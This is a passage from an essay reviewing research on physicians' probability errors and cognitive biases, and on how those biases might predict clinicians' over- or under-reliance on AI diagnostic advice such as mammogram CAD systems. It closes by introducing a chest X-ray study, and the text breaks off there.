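Later researchers found more disagreement among physicians than Eddy, who reported near-unanimity. Gigerenzer recalls in *Helping Physicians Understand Screening Tests Will Improve Health Care* that when he and Hoffrage gave German physicians the mammogram problem, the answers ranged from 1% to 90%, and 90% was the most common. The physicians made notes at the researchers' request, and these show several different mistakes. One clinic director with 32 years of experience reached 90% by adding the sensitivity to the false-positive rate. On the next problem, about a disease of the spine, the same director multiplied the sensitivity by the base rate, misplaced the decimal point and got 0.46%, which is far too low.

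Pathologists' answers were just as scattered. Galloway asked them about a patient with a 99% chance of tumour A and a 1% chance of tumour B. The patient's tissue then tests positive for a stain that marks 80% of B tumours and 10% of A tumours, which raises the probability of tumour B to 7.5%. The 43 consultants who answered gave figures from 0% to 100%. Their median was close, at 10%, but 38% gave at least double the right figure and 33% gave half of it or less. Trainees and medical students had the same median, so experience made no visible difference. Only about half of the consultants who took the survey answered this question, and those who skipped it may well have done worse.

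This weakens the prediction for any individual. A clinician who is bad at combining probabilities may overestimate or underestimate what an AI's alarm means, and we can't tell which just from knowing they are bad at it.

Lyman and Balducci (1993), in *Overestimation of test effects in clinical judgment*, asked 50 health professionals, 29 of them physicians, to estimate the base rate of cancer and how well mammography works. After a positive result, their estimates of the risk of cancer were higher than their own figures implied, so the error did not depend on being given unfamiliar figures. After a negative result, their estimates agreed with Bayes' theorem. If this pattern carried over to AI, clinicians would rely too much on its advice when it flags disease and about the right amount when it does not.

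The reassuring half of that pattern has not held up well. Newman and Kohn (2018), in *Cognitive Errors in the Diagnostic Process*, describe a study in which pediatricians considered a child who had a 30% chance of whooping cough before testing negative. The negative result should lower the chance to 18%, but two-thirds of the pediatricians put it above 30%, as if the result were evidence for the disease. Those who learned the test's sensitivity and specificity did worse than those who did not.

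Physicians may instead use base rates but have the wrong ones. Ataç, Küçükali and colleagues (2024), in *Family physicians overestimate diagnosis probabilities regardless of the test results*, interviewed 414 family physicians in Istanbul about six common situations. For a woman at routine breast screening, the median physician put the chance of cancer at 10% before the mammogram and 50% after a positive one. The researchers' figures, from published guidelines, were 0.2–0.3% and 2.5–8.7%. But 50% is reasonable if the starting estimate is 10%, since a positive result on a test like Eddy's would raise a 10% chance to 48%. Group medians can't prove that any one physician reasoned this way, but they suggest that much of the error came from the estimates physicians held before the test.

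At least one of this study's reference answers is unconvincing. For COVID-19, the researchers put the chance of infection at 45–56% before a test and 0.04% after a negative one. Those figures would require a swab test that misses fewer than one infection in 2,000. The physicians' median estimate of 50% after a negative test is surely too high, but the true figure is probably well above 0.04%.

The Istanbul physicians also answered a question about an imaginary disease, which gave them the base rate and the test's accuracy. Their median answer was 95%, and the right answer was 2%. The same two numbers appear in the Harvard experiment more than forty years earlier. A wrong belief about the base rate cannot explain the Istanbul result, because the question stated the base rate.

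So there seem to be two problems that need different remedies. Telling physicians the correct base rate can help if they have it wrong, but not if they ignore it. *Interpretation of results of PCR and B-D-glucan for the diagnosis of Pneumocystis*, a 2024 study of a rare pneumonia, gives some idea of how well the first remedy can work. The researchers asked 25 intensive care physicians how likely the disease was after a positive genetic test, and the typical answer was 22 percentage points too high. After a presentation of the study's results, it was 3 points too low. Physicians who had published on the disease started with the same bias as the others, and it shrank in both groups. However, the sample was small, and the presentation had more or less told the physicians the answers.

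### Counting people instead of percentages

The psychologists Gerd Gigerenzer and Ulrich Hoffrage gave the best-known reply to Eddy. They accepted that physicians get the mammogram problem wrong, but blamed the use of percentages to state it. They argued that a pocket calculator would produce garbage if someone entered binary numbers, but nobody would conclude from this that it can't multiply.

In their 1995 paper they imagined an old physician in a society without writing, who has seen 1,000 people in her lifetime. Ten had a certain disease, and 8 of those had a telltale symptom. So did 95 of the 990 people without the disease. When a new patient arrives with the symptom, she needs only two of these numbers:

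8 / (8 + 95) = 7.8%

She can ignore the base rate because her counts already include it. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage called such counts natural frequencies, and believed that human minds evolved to work with them, since percentages became common only in the nineteenth century. That evolutionary explanation is speculative, but their simpler argument, that the arithmetic takes fewer steps, doesn't depend on it.

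In experiments with students on 15 problems, switching from percentages to natural frequencies raised the share who reasoned correctly from 16% to 46%. Hoffrage and Gigerenzer found a rise from 18% to 57% among medical students. They then visited 48 physicians, who had practised for 14 years on average, and gave each two problems in percentages and two in natural frequencies. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1999) report that the physicians were right 46% of the time with natural frequencies. On every problem, the share of correct answers was at least double the share with percentages. The clinic director who had added 80% to 10% solved both natural-frequency problems and remarked on how easy they were.

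Even so, more than half of the physicians' answers were wrong. Studies of the general population are less encouraging. *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies* (Weber, Binder and Krauss, 2018) cites a meta-analysis in which natural frequencies raised the success rate from 4% to 24%. *Numeracy, frequency, and Bayesian reasoning* (Chapman and Liu, 2009) found in 342 college students that the benefit went mainly to those who were already good with numbers. Instruction may help those who are not. After Gigerenzer gave 150 gynaecologists a one-hour lecture, the share who understood what a positive mammogram means rose from 21% to 87%.

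Natural frequencies come closer than anything else in this literature to passing the fourth test, whether a bias points to a remedy that works. They also suggest why new software could be a special problem. The old physician had seen a thousand patients and learned what happened to each. A radiologist in the first week with an AI system has no such record of its alarms, and can't build one without being told which alarms turned out to be cancer.

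### Patients with coughs

All of these experiments used written problems, which is not how physicians normally work. Kuipers, Moskowitz and Kassirer (1988) noted that physicians rarely reason with mathematical probabilities in everyday practice. Three of the 51 physicians whom Hoffrage and Gigerenzer approached gave no numerical answers, either because they thought statistics meaningless for diagnosis or because they said they could not think in numbers.

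Christensen-Szalanski and Bushyhead (1981), in *Physicians' Use of Probabilistic Information in a Real Clinical Setting*, studied real patients instead. Nine physicians estimated the chance of pneumonia in 1,531 people who had come to a clinic with a cough. Their estimates were much too high. Even when they put the chance at close to 90%, their highest estimates, fewer than one in five patients had pneumonia. Yet the physicians appeared to use base rates correctly. Both findings can be true because a physician can adjust estimates sensibly from one patient to the next and still set all of them too high.

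This is a serious difficulty for predicting clinical behaviour from Eddy's mammogram problem. The physicians in the clinic had the experience that the problem leaves out, and with it they seem to have avoided base-rate neglect but not overestimation.

*From pre-test and post-test probabilities to medical decision making* (2024) suggests that physicians may overestimate probabilities because they include the cost of missing a disease in the number they report. It was responding to a survey in which 553 practitioners gave inflated probabilities both before and after tests. Newman and Kohn think so too. They cite a survey about a 58-year-old woman with chest pain, in which clinicians gave a torn aorta an average probability of 16%, higher than they gave acid reflux or anxiety, which are much more common but not fatal. On this view, the clinicians' numbers reflect how worried they are, much as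 Feinstein's chagrin factor would suggest.

If that is right, a wrong probability may do less damage than it seems to. The radiologist from the previous section considers a missed cancer 30 times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy, so for this radiologist a biopsy is worthwhile whenever the chance of cancer exceeds 1 in 31, or about 3%. In Eddy's problem, a positive mammogram justifies a biopsy whether the radiologist puts the chance of cancer at 7.8% or 75%. The mistake would change the decision only if the true probability were below 3% and the estimate above it, or if the radiologist then did something drastic that only a 75% chance could justify. Newman and Kohn also believe that clinicians are probably more consistent in their decisions than in their probabilities.

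Worry is a poor explanation for the answers about the imaginary disease, because the Istanbul physicians had no patient to worry about and still answered 95%. Physicians probably misunderstand what a test's figures mean and also raise their estimates for the disease they would least like to miss. Only the misunderstanding is an error of probability, but an experiment that asks clinicians for a percentage after showing them an AI's advice will pick up both.

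### Why honest physicians disagree

In 1984, Eddy turned from single tests to medical practice as a whole. In *Variations in Physician Practice*, he argued that uncertainty alone could produce much of the wide variation in how physicians in different places treat similar patients. Critics tended to suspect greed or incompetence. Columbia University's *The Clinician as Patient's Agent* lists the difficulties physicians face, from telling normal from abnormal and defining a disease to collecting accurate data, evaluating tests and measuring outcomes. Honest physicians can reach different conclusions at each of these steps.

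Small differences in physicians' initial estimates can lead to different decisions. Suppose two physicians see the same woman with the same positive mammogram, and both would order a biopsy if the chance of cancer were above 10%. Before the mammogram, one feels the lump and puts the chance at 1%, and the other puts it at 3%. By Bayes' theorem, the positive result raises the first estimate to 7.8% and the second to 20%. The first physician therefore waits and the second orders a biopsy, although neither has miscalculated.

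A review by New Zealand's Health Quality & Safety Commission (2014) gives some support to Eddy's explanation. Surgeons mostly agree about when to repair a groin hernia, and rates of that operation vary little. They have no such agreement about when to remove tonsils, and those rates vary a lot. According to the review, though, several researchers dispute whether uncertainty explains how individual physicians practise.

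For AI advice, the 1984 argument is mainly a reason to be careful about what researchers count as under-reliance. If software recommends a biopsy and the first physician declines, the physician may only have read the lump differently, or have a different view of how much harm an unnecessary biopsy does, even though the refusal looks like a rejection of good advice. Like Feinstein's observer variability, this kind of disagreement doesn't predict whether clinicians will rely on AI too much or too little. It probably matters most in decisions like tonsillectomy, where clinicians have no shared standard against which to check the software.

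### Whether physicians should calculate

Eddy thought that physicians should make their probabilities explicit and learn to combine them properly. Feinstein, who distrusted Bayesian diagnosis, wanted them to make their observations and reasoning explicit instead. Both objected to judgement that nobody else could inspect. In a later paper, Eddy and John Billings argued that the medical profession had to examine the scientific basis of what it did, because making physicians more efficient would not be enough to control costs.

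Eddy's remedy has a mixed record. According to Gigerenzer, few medical schools teach Bayes' theorem, and most students who learn it forget the formula within weeks of the exam. The pediatricians who did worse when given the test's sensitivity and specificity are another reason to doubt that more numbers alone will help. *Physician uncertainty and the art of persuasion* argues more broadly that calculation can't deal with all of a physician's uncertainty, and that expert panels and training in living with doubt are also useful.

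Software removes one of these obstacles by doing the arithmetic. A system that marks mammograms could also display what proportion of the women whose mammograms it marks have cancer, so the radiologist would not need Bayes' theorem. Someone would still have to supply the right base rate for that clinic's patients and define a positive reading. The radiologists in Elmore's study differed so widely in how many cancers they caught that no single sensitivity would have been right for all of them. Eddy's calculation depends on the agreed definitions and reproducible readings that Feinstein had asked for.

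## From lists of biases to predictions about AI advice

Most of the cognitive biases now listed in articles about diagnostic error come from psychologists, who were studying shortcuts in judgement before Eddy published the mammogram problem. Neither Feinstein nor Eddy wrote the list. To apply it to AI, researchers have to turn each bias into a testable prediction.

### Where the list came from

In *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman argued that people estimate probabilities with a few mental shortcuts, or heuristics, which usually work but sometimes cause large errors in a consistent direction. They described three. With representativeness, people judge how likely something is by how closely it resembles a typical case. With availability, they judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. With anchoring, they start from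 an initial number and adjust it too little. In one anchoring experiment, people watched a wheel of numbers stop and then estimated what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. The median estimate was 25% when the wheel stopped at 10 and 45% when it stopped at 65.

Arthur Elstein, a psychologist who studied medical reasoning, applied this work to physicians. Elstein's *Heuristics and biases* treats diagnosis as revising an opinion using imperfect information, with Bayes' theorem as the correct way to revise it. In *Evidence base of clinical diagnosis*, Elstein and Schwarz (2002) then listed seven heuristics and biases. They warned that nobody had established how common the resulting errors were, and believed expert clinicians were very likely right in most cases.

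The list grew much longer when Pat Croskerry, an emergency physician in Nova Scotia with a doctorate in psychology, catalogued thirty biases and failed heuristics for colleagues in *Achieving Quality in Clinical Decision Making* (Croskerry, 2002). The paper gave the harm each could do and a way to avoid it. Some were standard psychology, such as anchoring. Others had medical names, such as "zebra retreat", for backing away from a rare diagnosis. In 2003 Croskerry wrote about the same kinds of error in *Academic Medicine*, a journal for medical schools.

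Eight entries seem most useful for predicting how clinicians use AI advice, and only some of them come from Feinstein or Eddy. Eddy described the inverse error and gave medicine its best-known example of base-rate neglect, though Tversky and Kahneman had described the neglect earlier. Regret comes from Feinstein's chagrin factor, and observer variability was one of his main concerns. Neither is on Croskerry's list of thirty. Anchoring and availability come from Tversky and Kahneman, who would deserve the credit if anchoring turns out to predict how clinicians use AI. Confirmation bias and overconfidence come from other psychologists, and premature closure comes from research on diagnosis.

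Recent writing about AI draws mostly on the psychologists' part of the list. In *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias*, Conti, Capetti and colleagues (2026) apply a list of biases to AI in breast imaging and classify them as evidence-based or theoretical. The ones they classify as evidence-based are availability, non-availability (overlooking a diagnosis one has never met), confirmation bias, anchoring, automation bias, framing and premature closure. Framing is the closest to Feinstein's work. It occurs when the way someone presents a case changes how a radiologist reads it, as the patients' histories did in Elmore and Feinstein's study.

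### What each bias predicts

In the table, an alarm means that the software flags disease, and an all-clear means that it flags nothing or reports a low risk.

| Bias | Predicted error with AI advice | Worse when | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base-rate neglect and inverse error | Over-reliance on alarms, under-reliance on all-clears | The disease is rare | Clinicians discount alarms for rare diseases as much as Bayes' theorem requires |
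| Anchoring | Over-reliance if the AI answers first, under-reliance if the clinician does | Whoever answers first seems sure | The order does not affect the final answer |
| Premature closure | Over-reliance on an early suggestion, under-reliance on a late one | The first diagnosis fits the obvious facts | Clinicians search as thoroughly after a suggestion as without one |
| Confirmation bias | Over-reliance on advice that agrees with the clinician, under-reliance on advice that does not | The clinician already favours a diagnosis | Clinicians check both kinds of advice equally |
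| Overconfidence | Under-reliance | Confidence far exceeds accuracy | Overconfident clinicians accept right advice as often as others do |
| Availability | Either, depending on which case comes to mind | The case was recent or vivid | A memorable AI mistake does not change how clinicians treat later advice |
| Regret | Over-reliance on alarms, under-reliance on all-clears | A missed disease is much worse than a false alarm | Clinicians respond in the same way when the costs of the two mistakes change |
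| Observer variability | Neither in particular, but more changes of mind | Clinicians read the finding inconsistently | Clinicians follow advice equally often on findings they read consistently |

Base-rate neglect and the inverse error should make clinicians trust alarms too much in screening, as the previous section explained. The inverse error should also make them trust all-clears too little, as in the article Eddy quoted that overstated the risk of cancer after a negative mammogram. A physician who made the same mistake with a negative result from software would order unnecessary tests. In Croskerry's account, physicians neglect base rates because they match the patient to a typical picture of the disease, so a wrong suggestion of a rare disease should be most persuasive when the patient looks like the textbook case.

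A researcher could test this by telling one group of clinicians that 1% of patients have the disease and another group that 30% do, while keeping the software's accuracy the same. If the software were as accurate as Eddy's mammogram, an alarm would mean an 8% chance of disease in the first group and 78% in the second. If the two groups' estimates differ by that much, the clinicians are not neglecting the base rate.

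As the first section explained, we can't predict which way anchoring will push a clinician until we know what the anchor is. Elstein and Schwarz note that an anchor may be "given in the problem or subjectively formed". The software's answer is the first kind and the clinician's own impression is the second. An experimenter can test for anchoring by randomly assigning clinicians to see the software's answer before or after they form their own impression.

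Premature closure, which is easy to confuse with anchoring, means that a clinician stops looking too early. Royce, Hayes and Schwartzstein (2019), in *Teaching Critical Thinking*, describe a patient who is short of breath after an operation. Surgery raises the risk of a blood clot in the lungs, so the physician diagnoses a clot and misses the fluid in the lungs that a fuller examination would have shown. Software that suggested a clot at the start could cause the same mistake. But if the software correctly suggested fluid after the physician had settled on a clot, premature closure would lead the physician to ignore the suggestion.

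To detect premature closure, researchers need to record what clinicians do after seeing the advice, such as which tests they order and which parts of the record they open. If clinicians look at everything and still follow wrong advice, as in the "looking but not seeing" experiments that Lyell and colleagues cite, premature closure is the wrong explanation. Conti and colleagues suggest that AI could reduce premature closure by offering alternative diagnoses, which seems more likely if the software shows a list than if it shows one answer.

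Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. A radiologist who thinks a lump is benign may accept a benign rating from the software at once but look for faults in a malignant one. When the radiologist is wrong, this leads them to accept incorrect advice that matches their view and reject correct advice that contradicts it. The first error is hard to count, because a radiologist who agrees with the software hasn't necessarily relied on it. Time spent checking would be a better measure, since radiologists with this bias should spend less time checking advice they already agree with.

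Of the eight biases, overconfidence most clearly predicts whether clinicians will rely on AI advice too much or too little. Suppose a radiologist feels 90% sure of each of 100 readings but gets only 75 right, and knows that the software gets 85 right. When the two disagree, the radiologist compares 90 with 85 and keeps the original reading. A radiologist who knew the true figure was 75 would usually switch. The prediction concerns individual clinicians, so researchers should measure each one's confidence and accuracy before introducing the software. They also have to specify whether the clinician is overconfident in their own ability or the software's, because too much confidence in the software would produce the opposite error.

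Availability affects clinicians' beliefs about software as well as diseases. In Croskerry's example, a physician who has just seen a headache turn out to be bleeding around the brain thinks of bleeding when the next patient with a headache arrives. That physician would probably accept a false alarm for bleeding from the software too readily. A radiologist who remembers the software missing a cancer might reject its next ten all-clears, while one who remembers it finding a cancer that everyone else had missed might trust it too much. Conti and colleagues expect AI to reduce availability bias by directing attention to statistics instead of memorable cases, but this will only work if clinicians don't judge the AI itself by its memorable cases.

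Regret and the inverse error both lead clinicians to trust alarms too much and all-clears too little, so finding these errors in an experiment doesn't show which caused them. Researchers could separate the two causes by changing the consequences of each mistake while keeping the probabilities the same. For example, they could tell one group of radiologists that the hospital will review every missed cancer and another that it will review every unnecessary biopsy. Regret should make the groups treat the same alarm differently, but the inverse error should not. Asking radiologists to estimate probabilities would be less reliable, because worry about missing a disease can inflate their estimates too, as Elstein and Schwarz note.

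Croskerry describes a strategy in emergency medicine that resembles Feinstein's chagrin factor. When a patient has chest pain, the physician first rules out the five or so most dangerous causes. Croskerry considers this strategy safe but says it can lead to too many tests. It can sometimes hurt patients too. McNutt, Abrams and Hasler (2005), in *Diagnosing Diagnostic Mistakes*, made a rough calculation about aortic dissection, a tear in the body's main artery. They assumed that at most one patient with chest pain has a dissection for every 250 who have a heart attack or a related condition. They also assumed that finding the dissection promptly would always save the patient, and that delaying blood thinners to look for it would cause death or a heart attack in an extra 1% of the others. On these assumptions, looking for a dissection in everyone would harm two or three patients for each one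 it saved.

On those assumptions, the search is worthwhile only if the chance of dissection is above about 1%. Before any AI warning, the chance is 0.4%. A warning justifies the search if it is accurate enough to raise the chance past 1%. A physician who thought only about the worst possible regret would search after any warning, however unreliable.

Observer variability has no consistent direction, though a clinician whose own reading is unstable has little reason to resist the software's answer. It also makes every other entry on the list harder to measure. Suppose radiologists read 100 cases correctly, then see wrong advice and change 15 of their readings to wrong ones. If they would have changed 10 just by looking again, the advice caused only about 5 of the changes. Researchers therefore need a comparison group that reads the cases twice without advice.

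### Who answers first, and how sure they are

Four of the eight entries (anchoring, premature closure, confirmation bias and availability) can predict either over-reliance or under-reliance, which makes it easy to explain any result after the event. For example, Conti and colleagues describe two cases as anchoring, although the radiologist keeps an initial impression in one and gives it up in the other. In the first, a radiologist assumes that a lump is the same harmless cyst as before, despite new signs of cancer. In the second, a radiologist is worried about a lump's irregular edge, but drops the worry after seeing that the AI has given the lump a low score, and misses a cancer.

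Elstein and Schwarz's list has a similar problem. It includes anchoring, which makes people stay too close to where they started, and order effects, by which they mean that clinicians give more weight to information that comes later. We could therefore attribute a clinician's sticking with a first opinion to anchoring, and switching to the software's later one to an order effect. Both effects may be real, but we need to know when each occurs before we can predict whether a clinician will switch.

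A prediction about anchoring must first specify whether clinicians make their own estimate before or after they see the advice. Suppose a general practitioner's examination points to a 20% risk of cancer, a calculator gives 60%, and the two deserve equal weight. The practitioner should settle on 40%. If anchoring cuts the adjustment in half, a practitioner who starts at 20% will stop at 30%, while one who sees the calculator's figure first will stop at 50%. Their final estimates differ by 20 percentage points even though they have the same information.

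Most experiments on AI advice ask people to give their own answer first. If people anchor on that answer, these experiments will make them seem more resistant to advice than they would be in a clinic where the software has already marked the image.

Remedies for anchoring also depend on the order. Croskerry advises clinicians to avoid early guesses and wait for more information before forming an impression. Elmore and Feinstein's group instead recommended reaching a preliminary conclusion first. Clinicians who apply Croskerry's advice to software may have no opinion of their own when its answer appears. Those who follow Elmore and Feinstein's group will have one, but may be reluctant to change it.

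Second, we need to specify how sure the clinician and the software are. A clinician who is certain about the 20% will probably move less than one who was guessing, and a calculator that reports "60%" may be a stronger anchor than one that reports "somewhere between 30% and 80%". With both details specified, anchoring yields testable predictions. Among clinicians who answer first, the surest should move least towards right advice, and among those who see the software's answer first, the least sure of their own reading should stay closest to wrong advice.

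Researchers need the same two details for premature closure and confirmation bias. For availability, they also need to know which cases the clinician remembers, and supplying a memorable case is probably easier than asking about past ones.

### Whether experts can recognise a bias

Hospitals also use the list to explain mistakes that have already happened. Croskerry recommends a "cognitive autopsy", in which a trained reviewer tries to identify the biases behind a diagnostic error. An ordinary review might conclude that the physician failed to ask an important question. In *The challenge of cognitive science for medical diagnosis*, Croskerry, Campbell and Petrie (2023) argue that the reviewer should also ask whether a bias such as anchoring or availability stopped the physician from asking it. They believe biases give "consistent explanations" of what clinicians do.

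For that to work, different reviewers would have to find the same biases in the same case. Zwaan, Monteiro and colleagues tested whether they do in *Is bias in the eye of the beholder?* (2017). They recruited 37 physicians from the Society to Improve Diagnosis in Medicine, whose members could be expected to know about cognitive biases. Each physician read eight accounts of a doctor working up a patient and chose from a list the biases they thought the doctor had shown. The outcome implied that the diagnosis was correct in half of the accounts and wrong in the other half.

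The physicians did not agree about which biases were present. Kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, ranged from 0 to 0.044 for the individual biases. The ten radiologists who disagreed widely about mammograms had a median kappa of 0.47.

The outcome had a much larger effect on their answers. They reported an average of 1.75 biases when the diagnosis seemed right and 3.45 when it seemed wrong. This is hindsight bias, in which knowing how something turned out changes one's judgement of the decisions that led to it. According to Sherbino and Frank, in *#KeyLIMEPodcast 109*, only 8% of the reviewers thought there had been a diagnostic error when the outcome fitted the diagnosis, and 60% did when it did not. (Sherbino was one of the study's co-authors.)

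The reviewers reported nearly two biases per case even when the diagnosis was right. Zwaan and colleagues used ambiguous cases, so there may have been no clear bias to find, and one could object that this made the test unfair. But if so, the reviewers should have said there was no clear bias, and real diagnostic errors are often ambiguous too. Sherbino and Frank also mention the small sample, the possible lack of detail in the cases and the vague definitions of the biases. The vague definitions are a fault in the list of biases as well as in the study.

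McNutt and colleagues describe a case in which hindsight may have misled reviewers. A 50-year-old radiologist with shortness of breath thought his own chest X-ray was consistent with pneumonia. He later died of a heart attack and fluid in the lungs. Several radiologists who knew how he died found the X-ray consistent with fluid, and a commentator presented the case as a tragic diagnostic mistake. McNutt and colleagues disagreed, because radiologists often can't reliably distinguish pneumonia from fluid on an X-ray. They recommend that reviewers not know the patient's outcome when they judge how a physician reached a decision.

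The same precaution would help in reviews of AI incidents. Suppose a physician accepts a software suggestion after a brief check, and the suggestion turns out to be wrong. A reviewer who knows it was wrong will probably find automation bias, anchoring and premature closure. If the suggestion had been right, the same reviewer might have praised the physician for working efficiently.

The result is less of a problem for experiments. A researcher who randomly varies whether the AI answers first can detect anchoring by comparing the groups, without having to recognise it in any one clinician. The list is therefore more useful for deciding what to vary in an experiment than for explaining why a particular physician followed bad advice.

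### Missing knowledge or biased reasoning

Some researchers doubt that biases cause many diagnostic errors. Writers on bias usually divide thinking into System 1, which is fast and intuitive, and System 2, which is slow and analytic. They often attribute errors to System 1 and hope that System 2 will catch them. Norman (2024), in *Dual process models of clinical reasoning*, argues that errors come from both systems, and that clinicians make them because they lack access to the right knowledge rather than because they process information badly.

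The two views imply different remedies. If bias is the problem, teaching clinicians about biases and telling them to slow down should help. Extra time won't help a physician who can't think of the disease, however, if the problem is missing knowledge. In a comparison of two checklists, the one with questions about the user's own biases brought no significant benefit, but the one listing 25 possible diagnoses for the case improved accuracy. Royce and colleagues, who support the bias view, describe the results of teaching critical thinking as mixed and blame flaws in the studies. Croskerry and colleagues, who also support it, acknowledge decades of pessimism about correcting biases but think that a sustained combination of methods might succeed where a single course has not.

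Royce and colleagues defend the importance of bias with an analysis of more than 23,000 malpractice cases in Massachusetts. Diagnostic errors accounted for 20% of the cases, and 73% of those errors involved an identifiable lapse in clinical reasoning. Only 3% of the cases involved a lack of knowledge. The last two percentages can't be compared directly, because the 73% is a share of the diagnostic errors and the 3% is a share of all the cases. Lapses in reasoning account for about 15% of all the cases, which is five times the share involving a lack of knowledge but a much smaller gap than 73 to 3.

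Hindsight bias should also be strongest in malpractice cases, because the reviewers know that something went wrong. The same problem affects the finding, cited by Croskerry and colleagues, that almost 90% of malpractice claims over diagnostic errors involve failures of decision-making or judgement. A lapse in reasoning is also not necessarily a bias. Royce and colleagues count incomplete histories and inadequate examinations among the causes. They concede that these are not cognitive mistakes in themselves, but attribute them to bias when the physician fails to recognise that more information is needed.

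The two sides may also be describing some of the same errors in different words. Royce and colleagues say that even in the cases attributed to missing knowledge, the doctor was familiar with the disease but did not consider it. They take this as evidence against ignorance as the cause. But such a doctor also fits Norman's description of someone without access to the knowledge.

Better evidence for the bias view comes from an experiment by Krupat and colleagues, which Royce and colleagues describe. Medical students, residents and senior physicians worked through four cases in which contradictory information appeared halfway. The senior physicians were no more accurate than the students and were more inclined to keep their first impressions. If missing knowledge fully explained the errors, the senior physicians should have done better. Four cases are too few to establish that bias was responsible,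 but Royce and colleagues are probably right that researchers should look for its effects in difficult cases. A senior resident will recognise the classic signs of carbon monoxide poisoning early and has no reason to analyse further, so an easy case like this can't show whether bias matters.

Experiments with wrong AI advice could help separate the two explanations. If clinicians follow bad suggestions because they lack knowledge, specialists should reject more of them than trainees do, and teaching clinicians about the disease should help. If bias is the cause, specialists may do no better than trainees, and changing when the suggestion appears should matter more than teaching. Both causes could be present in the same experiment, since a clinician who knows less about a disease may also have a weaker first opinion and be easier to anchor.

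## Experiments on how clinicians weigh an AI's prediction

Eddy's physicians had to interpret a positive mammogram. Branch, Williams and colleagues (2022), in *How well do practicing radiologists interpret the results of CAD technology?*, gave radiologists nearly the same problem, but replaced the test result with the output of a computer-aided detection (CAD) system. If base-rate neglect and the inverse error carry over from medical tests to software, they should appear in the radiologists' answers.

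### Radiologists who saw only the verdict

The researchers recruited 28 radiologists at two annual meetings of the Radiological Society of North America. On each trial, a radiologist read four facts about an imaginary mammogram: the base rate of breast cancer in the woman's group, the CAD system's hit rate (sensitivity), its false-alarm rate, and whether it had classified the mammogram as positive or negative. The radiologist saw no image and moved a slider to show how likely the woman was to have cancer.

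In one condition, the base rate was 0.5%, the hit rate 95% and the false-alarm rate 5%, and the system called the mammogram positive. Bayes' theorem gives the chance of cancer:

(0.005 × 0.95) / (0.005 × 0.95 + 0.995 × 0.05) = 0.00475 / 0.0545 = 8.7%

Among 1,000 such women, the system would flag nearly all of the 5 with cancer, but also about 50 of the 995 without it.

Across all 40 combinations of facts, the radiologists' estimates were 30 percentage points too high on average, and ranged from 42 points too low to 100 points too high. Experience and specialty made no significant difference, although only three of the radiologists specialised in mammography.

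The base rate had no significant effect on the radiologists' answers, although in the example above, raising it from 0.5% to 5% should raise the chance of cancer from 8.7% to 50%. This suggests base-rate neglect, but when Branch and colleagues compared statistical models of the estimates, neither base-rate neglect nor the inverse error fully explained them. After a positive verdict, the radiologists took the false-alarm rate into account, though they gave it the wrong weight. Someone who made only the inverse error would have ignored it and answered about 95% after every positive verdict.

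They made these errors even though the screen also showed each rate as a frequency, such as "5 in 1000". The errors do not count against Gigerenzer and Hoffrage's remedy, because the frequencies shown were not natural frequencies in their sense. A radiologist who reads that 5 women in 1,000 have cancer and that the system flags 950 in 1,000 cancers still has to multiply the two rates.

The radiologists also overestimated the chance of cancer after negative verdicts. In half of these conditions the system had a hit rate of 100%. It never missed a cancer, so the chance of cancer after a negative verdict was zero, but the radiologists still gave higher estimates. They therefore trusted positive verdicts too much and negative verdicts too little, as both the inverse error and regret predict.

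Part of the 30-point overestimate probably comes from the choice of conditions. The right answer was below 10% in 36 of the 40 conditions and averaged about 5%, so there was very little room to guess too low. Someone who placed the slider at random would have been about 45 points too high on average. The radiologists were not answering at random, because they gave higher estimates after alarms than after all-clears. Many of the imaginary systems were also far worse than anything a hospital would buy. Three of the five false-alarm rates were 50% or more, and a system that flags 95% of women with cancer and 95% of women without it gives the radiologist no information.

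Branch and colleagues ran a second experiment, with 25 lay people, to test whether these errors affect decisions. Participants sometimes estimated the chance of cancer and sometimes decided whether to recall the woman for more tests. They recalled 83% of women after an alarm and 38% after an all-clear, and often recalled women whose chance of cancer was zero. Their estimates accounted for about half of the variation in their decisions. This suggests that the errors affect decisions, but the experiment did not include the radiologists, who know what a recall involves.

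### The same numbers in a different story

People might overestimate the chance of cancer because they dread missing it. To test this, Branch and Hegdé (2023), in *Toward a more nuanced understanding of probability estimation biases*, used the same numbers in different scenarios. The participants were 23 lay people, some of whom did more than one task. In one task, a CAD system had judged a mammogram. In another, a breathalyser had judged whether a driver was drunk, and in two more, a military drone had looked for an enemy sniper.

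The average overestimate was 33 points in the cancer task, the drunkenness task and the drone task that used the same numbers. Few people would dread missing a drunk driver as much as missing a cancer, so the result favours misunderstanding over worry as the cause. However, each task had only 12 or 13 people, too few to rule out a modest effect of worry. The participants were also lay people, who are not responsible for patients, and physicians may learn to fear missing a disease through their work.

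Branch and Hegdé concluded that no single bias explains these errors. The base rate, the false-alarm rate and the machine's verdict, together with their interactions, accounted for less than half of the variation in people's estimates. The verdict accounted for the largest share of the explained variation, 48% in the cancer task and 53% in the breathalyser task, while the base rate accounted for 2% and 0.6%. From these figures, people seem to have trusted the machine and ignored the base rate. Branch and Hegdé resisted that reading because no factor's share differed reliably from an equal one. But Bayes' theorem does not give every factor an equal share, so an equal share is a poor standard for judging whether people neglected a factor. They do seem right on the more modest point that people differ a great deal and that a single bias predicts any one answer badly.

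Radiologists do seem to respond to a base rate when they meet it case by case. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* describes 758 screening examinations, half of them from women with cancer. Radiologists had flagged 34% of them in ordinary screening, where cancer is rare. When other radiologists read them together as a set, with cancer in every second case, they flagged 59%. AI support brought this down to 46%. The AI's threshold came from a setting where cancer was rare, and on its own it flagged 36%. With its help, the radiologists correctly cleared more of the healthy women (85% instead of 67%) but detected fewer of the cancers (78% instead of 84%).

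The two groups of radiologists may have differed in other ways, and the second was reading for a study rather than for patients. Still, the contrast with Branch and colleagues' study is large. Showing their radiologists a base rate on a screen had no detectable effect, while reading a set of mammograms with many cancers apparently changed how suspicious radiologists were.

### Radiologists who also saw the X-ray

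In practice, a radiologist sees the image as well as the software's output. The largest experiment on how radiologists combine the two is reported in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026), in which 227 radiologists read chest X-rays from 324 past patients of Stanford's hospitals. Sometimes the radiologists saw only the X-ray. At other times they also saw the patient's clinical history, an AI's predictions, or both.

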